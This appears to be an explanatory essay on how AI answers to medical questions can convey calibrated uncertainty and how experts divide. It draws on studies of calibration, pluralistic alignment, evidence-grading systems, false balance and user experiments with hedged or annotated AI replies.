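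Training can also make a model more likely to signal doubt when it is wrong. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give a confidence score after its answer. The share of its wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 89% to 4%. In a second experiment, they trained a model to write a marker for uncertainty partway through its reasoning, which would let the software look something up before the model settled on an answer. The share of wrong answers that carried the marker rose from 38% to 59%, so about two in five still had no warning.

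### Two patients with the same 70%

Even a perfectly calibrated estimate of 70% can hide a disagreement. Suppose nine pathologists each give a probability of cancer for two patients, Anna and Ben. For Anna, all nine say 70%. For Ben, six say 95% and three say 20%, so the average is also 70%. If we have no reason to trust any of the nine more than the others, a bet that pays $100 if the patient has cancer is worth $70 in both cases.

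The uncertainty has different sources, however. A yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.21 for both patients. As with the economists' pooled forecasts, we can divide it into two parts:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each opinion + variance between the opinions

For Anna, the two parts are 0.21 and 0. For Ben, they are 0.085 and 0.125, so about three-fifths of his uncertainty comes from not knowing which pathologists are right.

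Suppose each patient must choose between surgery and monitoring, and that an unnecessary operation does 50 units of harm and an untreated cancer does 100. If the probability of cancer is 70%, the expected harm is 0.3 × 50 = 15 for surgery and 0.7 × 100 = 70 for monitoring, so both patients should have surgery if they must decide today. Monitoring would be better only if the probability of cancer fell below one in three.

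Suppose a laboratory could run another stain first. Ben's pathologists disagree because six expect the stain to be positive and three expect it to be negative. We give the six a two-in-three chance of being right.

1. If the stain is positive, the probability of cancer rises to 95%. Ben has surgery, with an expected harm of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5.
2. If it is negative, the probability falls to 20%. Ben chooses monitoring, with an expected harm of 0.2 × 100 = 20.
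3. Before the result, his expected harm is therefore ⅔ × 2.5 + ⅓ × 20, or about 8.3.

The stain reduces Ben's expected harm from 15 to 8.3, so it is worth having unless the harm from the delay is more than 6.7. If Anna's pathologists agree that no stain would give them useful information about her slide, ordering one would only delay her surgery. A tenth pathologist would probably say 70% too.

The stain helps Ben because one possible result would change his decision. If six pathologists had said 82.5% and three 45%, the average would still be 70%, but surgery would be the better choice whichever group was right, so the stain would not help him. More testing can also be useful when the experts agree on 70%. Anna's pathologists might all say 70% because the sample was small, and recommend a second biopsy.

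A chatbot that says "70%" could be describing either patient, or it could be missing something that any pathologist would see. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) shows that ordinary calibration can't distinguish a model that gives a probability to ambiguous slides from one that can't tell clear slides apart, but two independent expert opinions on each slide can. Suppose a chatbot says 70% for many slides. If each slide is so ambiguous that 70% of pathologists would call it cancer, two pathologists will disagree on 42% of the slides. If 70% of the slides are clearly cancer and the rest clearly are not, the two will never disagree, and a patient with any of these slides should ask a pathologist.

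Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this idea into a way of training models. The model predicts one expert's answer, then sees that answer and predicts a second expert's. If it gives "cancer" a 70% probability both before and after seeing the first expert choose it, its first prediction already reflected how experts divide on slides like this one. If the probability rises to 100%, the model could not initially distinguish a clear case from an ambiguous one. They tested the method on ambiguous images, an artificial language task and simulated navigation, and it estimated gaps in the models' knowledge more accurately than existing techniques.

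## Getting an AI answer to report how experts divide

Ben, whose nine pathologists divided six to three, would learn more from "about two-thirds of pathologists would call this cancer" than from "cancer, 70%". A single AI answer could include the first statement. If chatbots could report such divisions reliably, the argument's second premise, that a single AI answer leaves out experts' disagreement, would no longer hold.

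### Three things an answer could report

Suppose again that 60 of 100 specialists recommend surgery for a certain cancer and 40 recommend radiotherapy. The table shows three ways a chatbot could describe the dispute. The findings in the table are invented for illustration.

| What the answer reports | Example | What the patient still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The reasonable views | "Some specialists recommend surgery and others radiotherapy." | Whether 40 specialists in 100 prefer radiotherapy or only two |
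| The share of experts behind each view | "In a survey of 100 specialists, 60 recommended surgery and 40 radiotherapy." | Whether good trials support either side |
| The strength of the evidence | "Low-certainty evidence suggests that patients live longer after surgery." | How specialists divide |

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) uses the term *Overton pluralism* for presenting every reasonable answer to a question. (In politics, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable.) The paper counts an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The second condition is too generous for medicine unless the population consists of qualified specialists, because a popular remedy may have no evidence behind it.

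Sorensen and colleagues also define *distributional pluralism*, which means giving each answer as often as some population does. If 60% of that population preferred surgery and 40% preferred radiotherapy, the model would recommend surgery to about 60 patients in 100 and radiotherapy to the other 40. This may suit researchers who want to simulate a survey, but each patient would still read only one recommendation. To help a patient, the answer has to state the *expert distribution*, which is the share of qualified experts who hold each competing view.

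### Listing the views

Post-training can make models better at listing views, even though it makes their repeated answers more alike. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that post-training shifts models towards longer answers, each combining information that the model would previously have spread over several.

The review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gives two measures of such a list. *Coverage* is the share of defensible views that the answer includes, and *validity* is the share of the answer's views that are defensible. Suppose specialists regard surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring as defensible, and a chatbot lists surgery, radiotherapy, a special diet and a herbal remedy. Its coverage is two in three and its validity is two in four. Coverage alone is a poor target because a chatbot could reach full coverage by listing every treatment on the internet.

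*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how many of people's differing views AI replies represent, using 1,208 Americans and 60 questions, many of them about politics or personal values. Participants wrote down their own view and rated how well replies from eight models represented it. The researchers grouped people with similar opinions and counted a view as covered if its holders gave the reply an average of at least 4 out of 5. By this measure, the models covered 39% of views on average, and the eight models' replies taken together covered 69%.

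This test is demanding because a reply can mention a view without satisfying the people who hold it. Also, the participants were members of the public, so the result doesn't show that chatbots leave out oncologists' views.

Medicine offers closer evidence. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, wrote 50 cases with two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. Twenty-five physicians chose an option in each case, and in 24 cases neither option got more than 70% of their votes. Twelve models then advised on each case ten times.

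The models' explanations mentioned 86% of the relevant values, such as the patient's autonomy or the duty to avoid harm, counting both sides equally. But a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. The correlation between how much a model's recommendations varied and how much the physicians disagreed was, on average, almost exactly zero. So a patient would read arguments for both options without learning that physicians were evenly split.

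The researchers had told the models to choose and never asked them how physicians would divide. When they removed the instruction to choose, about 99% of replies still recommended one option. A model might report the split better if asked for it directly.

### Predicting which cases will divide doctors

Researchers were trying to predict disagreement among doctors before today's chatbots existed. In *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition programs to find the patients who most needed a second opinion. The study used photographs of the retina that doctors had graded from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness.

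One of their measures of disagreement was the chance that two grades drawn at random from the doctors' grades would differ:

disagreement = 1 − the sum of the squared shares

For a six-to-three split, this is 1 − (4/9 + 1/9), or 4/9. (Two different members of the panel would disagree half the time. The formula gives a slightly lower figure because it allows the same member to be drawn twice.)

A program can learn to predict the grades and then calculate the disagreement from its predictions, or it can learn to predict the disagreement directly. Raghu and colleagues proved that the first method is biased when doctors have information the program lacks. Suppose two equally large groups of patients have identical photographs but different medical histories. Doctors who know the histories all see disease in the first group and none in the second. A program given only the photographs would assign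 disease a 50% chance and so predict that doctors disagree half the time, although they never do. A program trained on the disagreement would learn to predict that doctors agree about such photographs.

In practice the difference was small. When the researchers compared a photograph that had divided doctors with one that hadn't, the direct method scored the first higher 78.1% of the time, compared with 76.6% for the best version of the other method. They also ranked a separate set of photographs by how far individual doctors' grades fell from a consensus that specialists had reached by discussion. The direct method predicted this ranking about as well as the grades of five doctors did.

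### Training on every expert's label

A language model can learn from expert disagreement in a similar way. Suppose a developer trains a model on the slide that six pathologists called cancer and three did not, and let q be the probability that the model gives to cancer. If the developer keeps only the majority label, the training penalty is:

−ln(q)

This falls towards zero as q approaches 100%, so training pushes the model towards certainty. If the developer keeps all nine labels, the penalty is:

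−(6/9) ln(q) − (3/9) ln(1 − q)

The penalty is lowest when (6/9)/q = (3/9)/(1 − q), which gives q = 2/3. It is 0.64 there and rises to 1.10 if the model puts 96% on cancer. With the majority label alone, the penalty would be lower at 96% (0.04) than at two-thirds (0.41).

This is the same penalty used when models first learn from text, but here each pathologist counts once, however much they have published. The developer doesn't need nine labels for every slide, because a model can learn the shares from many similar slides with one label each. At least some slides still need two labels, to show whether pathologists disagree about the same slide.

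Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) tried a more elaborate version on two small models in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*. They used posts that three to six people had labelled as sarcastic or not, positive or negative, and offensive or not. The models learned to give a label, an explanation and a confidence score meant to match the share of people who chose that label.

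In the first stage, the model imitated examples. Compared with a unanimous slide, a six-to-three slide would, under the researchers' settings, give the label less than half the weight and the explanation, which covers why people might disagree, more than four times the weight. In the second stage, the model earned rewards for good explanations and accurate shares. On our slide, "cancer, 67%" would earn 1 for accuracy, while "cancer, 96%" is 29 points too high and would earn 0.71.

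The table gives the average gap between the model's figure and the human share across the three tasks, in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen-3 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None for these tasks | 31 | 31 |
| Majority label only | 22 | 25 |
| Label, explanation and confidence | 16 | 15 |
| Full two-stage method | 15 | 14 |

Most of the improvement over the majority label came from adding explanations and confidence to the training examples. The rest of the method added only about one point. The models predicted the majority label about as accurately as models trained only on that label.

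The models' training carried over only partly to new tasks. On sarcasm, Qwen-3 was off by 42 points without training, by 26 after training only on offensive posts, and by 15 after training on sarcasm. A developer who wants to predict how oncologists divide would therefore probably need labels from oncologists.

### Whether reasoning helps

Few developers have such labels, so it matters how well ordinary models predict disagreement without them. Ni, Fan and colleagues tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) on hate speech, emotions in posts and preferences between chatbot replies. They gave models of five sizes the same instructions as the human labellers.

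Asking an AI what share of people would choose a label worked much better than asking it ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. On the items that divided people most, asking for the share gave the more accurate result in 98% of comparisons. A patient who wants to know how specialists divide is therefore better off asking what share of them hold each view than repeating the question.

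Ordinary chat models predicted the shares better when researchers asked them to think step by step. But models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did worse than chat models in 82% of comparisons on the most divisive items. Neither kind was clearly better on randomly chosen items.

Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which a reasoning model and a chat model from the same developer made different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model assumed that everyone would apply the instructions the same way, while the chat model considered how people's backgrounds might lead them to choose different labels. The reasoning models date from early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

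None of the models did well on the divisive items. The smaller side always had at least a third of the labels, so a program that answered "50%" every time would have been off by at most 17 points. The language models were off by 19 to 29 points on average, depending on the task and the kind of model. On four of the five sets of divisive items, a much smaller program trained on thousands of human labels did better than the best language model.

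Newer models also have trouble predicting people's opinions. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) compared three models' predictions with the survey answers of 340 people. In four of six comparisons, the models did worse than a simple statistical formula that used the same six facts about each person. Prompts that helped the models predict individuals' answers could make their predictions of the overall split less accurate.

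All these studies used members of the public or paid labellers. Experts might be easier to predict because they write down their reasons, or harder to predict because few surveys record how they divide.

### Grading the evidence

Even when nobody knows how specialists divide, an answer can report how strong the evidence is. Many writers of medical guidelines use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* calls for a separate rating for each important outcome, so the evidence about a treatment could be strong on survival and weak on side effects.

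In *Core GRADE 4* (2025), evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low. Reviewers lower the rating for problems such as biased methods, imprecise results or conflicting studies. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large. If several trials of surgery were small and gave conflicting results, reviewers might lower the rating two steps, from high to low.

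GRADE takes account of inconsistency between studies, but not of disagreement between doctors. Doctors can follow similar approaches even without strong evidence. Trip Database, a company that runs a medical search engine, gives the example of Dravet syndrome, a rare form of epilepsy. Doctors follow recognisable patterns in treating it, although no strong studies compare the treatments. Doctors can also disagree about what to do when the evidence is good. For example, oncologists may accept the same well-measured risk but disagree about whether it justifies chemotherapy.

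The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, rates evidence and agreement separately. Its *AR5 Uncertainty Guidance Note* bases confidence in a finding on both, with evidence rated as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high. A chatbot could use the same words to report "limited evidence, high agreement" for Dravet syndrome, so that a patient doesn't mistake doctors' agreement for proof.

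But these scales can confuse readers. The IPCC also combines evidence and agreement into a level of confidence, and has a separate probability scale on which "extremely likely" means at least 95%. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* points out that this sometimes makes IPCC reports hard to follow. According to *Confident, likely, or both?*, critics have also complained that authors apply the terms inconsistently.

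Trip Database is testing a simpler approach in its AI service, AskTrip, which offers a short answer and a longer one that describes gaps in the evidence. The company reports that the two answers usually reach the same conclusion, and suggests treating any difference as a sign that the evidence is fragile. It has described only a few examples, so it isn't clear how often a difference would mean that.

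Some doubts don't fit any of these formats. Flynn (2025), in *Beyond Quantification*, summarises a paper by Sylvie Delacroix and colleagues about cases such as a doctor who suspects that a patient is suffering domestic abuse. A percentage would help little there, and the AI system might do better to suggest open-ended questions. Delacroix and colleagues argue that professions should decide together how AI systems express this kind of uncertainty.

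### Most questions have no expert survey

The simplest way to learn how specialists divide is to ask them, but this takes a lot of their time. Chandak and colleagues needed about an hour of unpaid work from each of their 25 physicians. Even HealthBench, the collection that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, usually has only two graders per case, too few to reveal many of the divisions among physicians.

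Small panels also give imprecise estimates of how experts divide. If 60% of all specialists prefer surgery, the share in a random sample of 25 will usually fall between 41% and 79%. With 100 specialists, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Chandak's panel was not a random sample, which adds uncertainty.

Where a survey exists, a link to it would let the patient check how many specialists took part, when, and what they were asked. Links to named experts or conflicting studies can show that a dispute exists, but not how many specialists are on each side. If there is no survey, the chatbot should say that the split is unknown or that its figure is a guess.

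### Published papers don't count experts

When there is no survey, a model can estimate how experts divide from what they have published. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) did this for high-temperature superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. A language model scored how much papers supported each rival explanation. The overall pattern of scores hardly changed when the researchers reworded the instructions or used another model.

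This stability suggests that the model read the papers consistently, but every model that reads the same papers will inherit their biases. For instance, specialists who publish more count for more, as in the example of surgery and radiotherapy. Counting authors instead of articles would correct that bias but would still leave out specialists who publish nothing.

Expert opinion also changes over time. The superconductivity study found that one explanation dominated at first and that the field later split among several. A count that pooled papers from every decade would overstate current support for that first explanation.

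Links to conflicting studies would help readers see when each study was published and the reasons for each side. But if the model linked to three studies for surgery and one for radiotherapy, readers might mistake that ratio for the balance of expert opinion. Only a survey of specialists would show what share favors each treatment.

### When a list makes a fringe view look equal

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines *false balance* as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or a clear consensus favours one. Journalists have long struggled with this. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that about half of the articles they sampled from four leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the view that people contribute to global warming and the view that natural changes explain it.

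Training a chatbot to list more views could produce the same problem. On a question about gun control, Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six views, one held by about 61% of participants and another by about 5%. Their main score gives the same credit for covering either. They also offer a version of the score that weights each view by its number of supporters. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or certainty behind each answer, though they note that this is difficult for models.

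A small minority of experts is sometimes right, and the patient may want to know its reasons. A chatbot that left out any view with less than, say, 5% support would hide them. "Ninety-seven specialists in 100 advise against this treatment" includes the minority without making it look larger than it is.

Current chatbots don't seem especially prone to false balance. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found that models did not retreat from the scientific consensus when users expressed doubt. For some models, though, this was a side effect of how they handled the user's scepticism, and it did not carry over to longer conversations or other subjects. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) tested chatbots on conspiracy theories and found that they generally countered the theories with facts, but Grok-2 Mini's "Fun Mode" often presented both sides.

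Chatbots can also make a disagreement look smaller than it is. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models cover fewer views once a user reveals their own. A patient who writes "I'd prefer to avoid surgery" might therefore hear less of the case for surgery.

Links to named experts could make false balance worse, because one name on each side makes experts look evenly divided. A survey would show the real proportions. Links to studies help only if the studies are well chosen. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes a chatbot that gave misleading answers that looked knowledgeable after the researchers supplied it with fringe physics papers. Links to those papers would only have made the answers look better supported.

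### One model's account of a dispute

When a chatbot reports that specialists are divided, the patient is relying on one model's judgment of what the specialists think, and another model might judge differently. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), three leading models used the same criteria to mark the same answers to a set of diagnostic cases. Gemini's marks averaged 74%, the same as physicians' marks, but GPT-5's averaged 59% and Claude's 57%.

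*PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models also overestimate the number of viewpoints and misread concessions when they summarise debates. For example, a specialist might write, "Although radiotherapy avoids an operation, surgery remains the better choice." A model that counted this as support for both treatments would make the specialists look more divided than they are.

With links to the sources, a patient could check the model's summary of a named expert's view against the expert's own words, or its figure against the one in a survey. Conflicting studies are harder for a layperson to check, but a doctor could do it. The links would not reveal an expert or a study that the model had left out. To find those, the patient would need another search, a second model or a specialist who knows the field.

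## How people use displayed disagreement and uncertainty

Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that six of nine pathologists saw cancer on a slide and three did not. The patient may respond by asking for another stain before surgery. But the patient may instead conclude that pathologists are incompetent, or skip the sentence and look for the diagnosis. The argument's fourth premise, that people would have used the information if they had seen it, holds only if they respond in something like the first way.

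### Vague agreement and precise disagreement

If two pathologists both put the chance of cancer between 50% and 90%, the patient is left about as uncertain as if one had said exactly 50% and the other exactly 90%. But *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found in three studies that people generally preferred two sources who gave the same vague message to two who gave conflicting precise ones, even when the messages were equally informative. They also judged the conflicting sources less credible.

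Smithson suggests two explanations. Conflict may make people suspect that the sources are untrustworthy. It also forces them to disagree with at least one source, whereas when two sources give the same vague answer, people can agree with both and only have to deal with the uncertainty.

People strongly preferred vagueness to conflict when the outcome was good. When it was bad, they were almost evenly split between the two, and when a bad outcome was likely they preferred conflict, perhaps because one of the two sources then gave them some hope. So a patient who probably has cancer may mind disagreement between experts less than the general finding suggests. But conflicting sources lost credibility whether the outcome was good or bad.

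Smithson, Priest and colleagues (2019), in *Ambiguity and Conflict Aversion When Uncertainty Is in the Outcomes*, asked 470 North American adults to imagine running an art gallery and hiring experts to spot forgeries. One pair of experts was unsure about some works and reported that between 8 and 12 of 20 were genuine. In another pair, one expert counted 8 and the other 12. Participants preferred the unsure pair in 65% of choices when they saw a summary, and in 57% when they saw the experts' verdicts on each work instead. Seeing exactly where experts differ may make conflict less off-putting, which is a reason to show patients the pathologists' reports as well as the count. With either format, participants chose a pair of experts who agreed on every work more than 80% of the time.

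People's aversion to conflicting information may also depend on whether they can choose vague information instead. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* describes an experiment with bets for money. Participants treated conflicting odds from two sources much like a vague range of odds when the other option was a small certain payment, but they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting bet when the other option was a vague one. *Preference Reversal in Informationally-Conflicted Decisions* (Dan, Sanghvi and Levy, 2023) reports that participants in similar direct choices picked the conflicting bet only 22% of the time.

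A patient who reads one chatbot's account of a disagreement among experts has no vaguer account to compare it with, so they may treat the disagreement much like a range. People's aversion to such disagreement could matter more when they choose which chatbot to use, because a chatbot that reports disputes has to compete with others that don't.

### How people explain experts' disputes

Whether a patient treats disagreement among experts as a warning depends on what they think caused it. Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015), in *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, asked Americans why experts might disagree about 56 forecasts in seven fields, including terrorism and economics. People with little education or little knowledge of the topic were the most likely to blame incompetence. Those who said they knew more about the topic tended to blame financial or ideological bias. More educated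 people were the most likely to cite the subject's complexity and randomness.

Only the last explanation makes the split evidence that the matter is uncertain. Someone who thinks the three dissenting pathologists are incompetent will follow the other six and see no need for another stain, and sometimes that would be correct. But the count alone doesn't show which explanation applies, so many patients will probably rely on the one they already favour.

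Experts may hesitate to report uncertainty for fear of losing the public's trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) tested this fear in five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment and migration. Some figures came with a numerical range, and others with a statement that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

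People noticed the uncertainty in both cases, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. A chatbot that reported "60% of specialists, give or take 10 points" would therefore probably lose little trust. But these experiments didn't test whether people made better decisions.

### What readers infer from an AI's wording

Most AI answers come without a count or range, so readers have to judge them by how they sound. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works. In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 answers with explanations from one of three models and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated the model's confidence from its word probabilities, which participants could not see.

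The models' confidence had a ranking score of 75 to 78% for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 50% is chance. The readers' estimates scored only 59 to 60%, so very little of the useful information about uncertainty in the models' probabilities reached them.

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the explanations varied in length and opened with phrases such as "I am sure" or "I am not sure". Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers' confidence also varied with the opening phrases, and was lowest for answers that began "I am not sure".

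The researchers then kept only the responses in which the phrase happened to match the model's confidence. In this subset, readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy. But they did no better than before when they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves.

Participants knew more about when to doubt the model, but had only their own knowledge to use instead. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A patient with a doubtful diagnosis is better off if they can ask for another reading of the slide.

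### Hedges on medical answers

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and allowed them to look things up. One group had no AI. The others saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, half of which were wrong. The replies were adapted from real ones by Microsoft's Copilot. In two of these groups, half the replies began with a hedge, which was first-person in one group (such as "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal in the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems").

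Participants without AI got 74.2% of the questions right. Those who used an AI that was wrong half the time got 63.9% right when its replies had no hedges, 67.9% when it used impersonal hedges, and 72.8% when it used first-person hedges. The improvement from impersonal hedges was not statistically significant, but first-person hedges prevented most of the drop in accuracy.

The researchers assigned these hedges at random, so the hedges gave no clue about which replies were wrong. They seem to have worked by making people more careful. When the AI was wrong, people who saw no hedges got the answer right 33.0% of the time, while those in the first-person group got it right 52.0% of the time for hedged replies and 43.6% for unhedged ones. Seeing some hedges apparently made people warier of unhedged replies too.

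That wariness makes people less accurate when the AI is right. In the first-person group, a hedge on a correct reply lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3.0 points, compared with a gain of 8.4 points when the reply was wrong. If people reacted the same way to a better system, hedging every reply would do more harm than good once the system was right more than about 74% of the time. With a system that was right 90% of the time, hedging every reply would lower users' accuracy by about 1.9 points, while hedging only the wrong ones would raise it by about 0.8. These are rough figures from an exploratory analysis, but they show why an AI should hedge mainly on doubtful answers.

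The first-person hedge was more effective, but it also made people less willing to use the system. Willingness averaged 2.91 on a five-point scale among people who saw it, compared with 3.25 among those who saw no hedges and 3.36 among those who saw impersonal ones. A company that chose its wording by what users liked could therefore drop the version that helped them most.

People also explained the two hedges differently. About 21% of the first-person group attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often thought the question was hard or that the AI had found conflicting information. "Specialists disagree about this" resembles the impersonal hedge, so readers might understand it correctly and still change their behaviour less than they would after a first-person hedge. However, the difference in accuracy between the two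 groups could be due to chance.

### Marking the doubtful parts of an answer

A long answer may be reliable in one sentence and doubtful in the next, and a hedge at the start doesn't show which sentences are doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared ways of displaying uncertainty in an experiment with 192 people. Participants answered eight medical questions with the help of AI replies, half of which were wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw no display of uncertainty, another saw a single percentage for the whole reply, a third saw a diagram with a percentage for each step of the reasoning, and a fourth saw the less probable words shaded in red.

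None of the displays made participants more accurate. Shading words raised participants' agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% of answers. Agreement rose by 5.9 points when the AI was right and by 5.6 when it was wrong, so the gains and losses cancelled out. Perhaps participants assumed the unshaded words were reliable.

The diagram made people less confident in their own answers, but they also searched the web less often, on 25% of questions instead of 34%. One participant saw no need to verify because the AI tool had summarised "all key information". People may therefore treat a detailed display of doubt as a substitute for checking, even though it should encourage them to check.

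The uncertainty percentages may have been inaccurate, and more accurate ones might have helped participants more. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used common methods and did not select replies for which the percentages were accurate. They note that such percentages are often overconfident even when the answer is wrong.

Do and Geyer (2025), in *Hide or Highlight*, avoided this problem by using errors that people had already identified. They recruited 148 employees of their own company, IBM, who read AI-written biographies in which about 43% of the facts were wrong. After each one, participants judged whether a particular statement about the person was true, and they could check Wikipedia first. One group read the original text. The other groups read versions that treated the errors in four different ways:

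- highlighting the wrong parts
- highlighting the correct parts
- deleting the wrong parts
- making the wrong parts vague, so that a move "to Paris in 1950" became a move "to another country in the 1950s"

Participants judged the statements most accurately when the researchers had deleted the errors or made them vague, and least accurately when the researchers had highlighted the errors. The deleted and vague versions both led to clearly better accuracy than the highlighted one, but their advantage over the original text could be due to chance. Participants also trusted the AI more in the deleted and vague versions than in the original.

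Deletion had an unusual advantage here because the researchers knew which statements were false. A real system would delete some true statements and keep some false ones. Deletion also works better for errors than for disputes. If a chatbot removed every claim on which pathologists had split six to three, the remaining answer might be more reliable, but the patient would not learn that they had disagreed.

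### When an AI disagrees with a doctor

Chen, Sun and colleagues studied open disagreement between two advisers in *When AI Disagrees* (2026). They offered 135 American adults an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered to ask an AI assistant for a second opinion. The assistant either agreed or disagreed.

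When the AI assistant disagreed with the doctor, participants thought the medicine was more uncertain, which reduced their trust in the doctor. When it agreed, they found the recommendation more credible but the doctor lazier. Tutella (2026), in *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, adds that disagreement created more doubt among people who believe machines are more accurate and objective than humans.

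The participants interpreted disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, as the fourth premise requires. But the experiment can't show whether they were right to trust the doctor less, because it did not measure whether the recommendation was correct. Less trust would be sensible if the recommendation was doubtful, but harmful if it put people off a treatment that would have worked.

### Whether showing disagreement does harm

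One might object that patients are better off not seeing experts disagree. Visible disagreement may confuse them and delay treatment they need, and people who profit from doubt can exploit it, as tobacco companies once did.

Some evidence suggests that visible disagreement confuses people. Rebekah Nagler (2014), in *Adverse Outcomes Associated With Media Exposure to Contradictory Nutrition Messages*, found that Americans who had seen more contradictory reports about foods such as wine and fish were more confused about nutrition. More confused people were more likely to distrust nutrition advice in general, and those who distrusted it were less inclined to follow even undisputed advice, such as eating fruit and vegetables. This was a survey, so it can't prove that the reports caused the distrust. But Kim and colleagues' participants also seemed to become warier of replies without a hedge.

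This is a good argument against reporting every minor dispute, but a weaker one against reporting a six-to-three split over whether to operate. Explaining the cause of a disagreement may also limit the confusion. S. Shyam Sundar, a researcher on the Dr. Alex experiment, suggests in Tutella's article that a doctor could point out, for example, that the AI's data came mostly from white Western patients and may not apply to the patient being treated. The experiment did not test this advice.

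None of these experiments measured delays in treatment. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people took about 23 seconds longer over a reply with an impersonal hedge than over one without, which matters little if they used the time to check. Longer delays can harm patients. One patient bled from a tumour while waiting for a second opinion. But a chatbot can report that experts disagree without advising the patient to wait. Ben's pathologists split six to three, and surgery was still the better choice if he had to decide that day. An answer could include both facts.

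The worry about exploitation has more support. The University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* (2016) examines whether journalists can quote experts on both sides without distorting how divided the experts seem. Derek Koehler, a psychologist at Waterloo, tested this in *Can journalistic "false balance" distort public perception of consensus in expert opinion?* (2016). All participants saw how many experts on a panel took each side of various issues, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling the issues with strong consensus from the divided ones.

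Even an accurate count of the experts on each side doesn't fully protect readers from false balance. Patients still need the experts' reasons, so an AI answer could give the count first and repeat it beside the minority's reasons. But Koehler's result suggests this might not entirely solve the problem.

Hiding how many experts agree would not protect people from manufactured doubt either. Van der Linden and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, told some of their roughly 2,000 American participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. This raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. Others saw a petition in which 31,000 people with science degrees supposedly rejected that conclusion, and their estimates fell by about 9 points. Among people who saw both, the messages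 cancelled out. Adding a general warning about misleading tactics preserved about a third of the gain, and adding a detailed explanation of the petition's flaws preserved about two-thirds.

People who had seen only the petition had nothing to weigh it against, so an accurate count of expert opinion helped even when it did not fully offset the petition's effect. But the petition was also a count, and very few of its signatories were climate scientists. A chatbot that reports how experts are divided therefore also has to report which experts it counted.

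### Which displays improved decisions

Three of the experiments measured how often people made correct decisions with and without a display of uncertainty. An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.

| Study and display | Correct without it | Correct with it | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: first-person hedge | 64% | 73% | Less willingness to use the system |
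| Impersonal hedge | 64% | 68%* | Less agreement with hedged replies |
| Villavicencio and colleagues: one percentage | 66% | 62%* | Less confidence in own answers |
| Diagram of reasoning steps | 66% | 65%* | Fewer web searches |
| Shaded words | 66% | 65%* | More agreement with the AI |
| Do and Geyer: errors highlighted | 78% | 66%* | No clear change in trust |
| Correct parts highlighted | 78% | 78%* | No clear change in trust |
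| Errors deleted | 78% | 86%* | More trust |
| Errors made vague | 78% | 90%* | More trust |

Only the first-person hedge clearly improved decisions compared with the same AI answers shown plainly. Deleting errors or making them vague clearly raised trust but may not have improved decisions. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, wording that matched the model's confidence helped readers judge the answers but did not improve their own choices. The assistant's disagreement with Dr. Alex changed trust, but nobody measured how it affected the quality of decisions.

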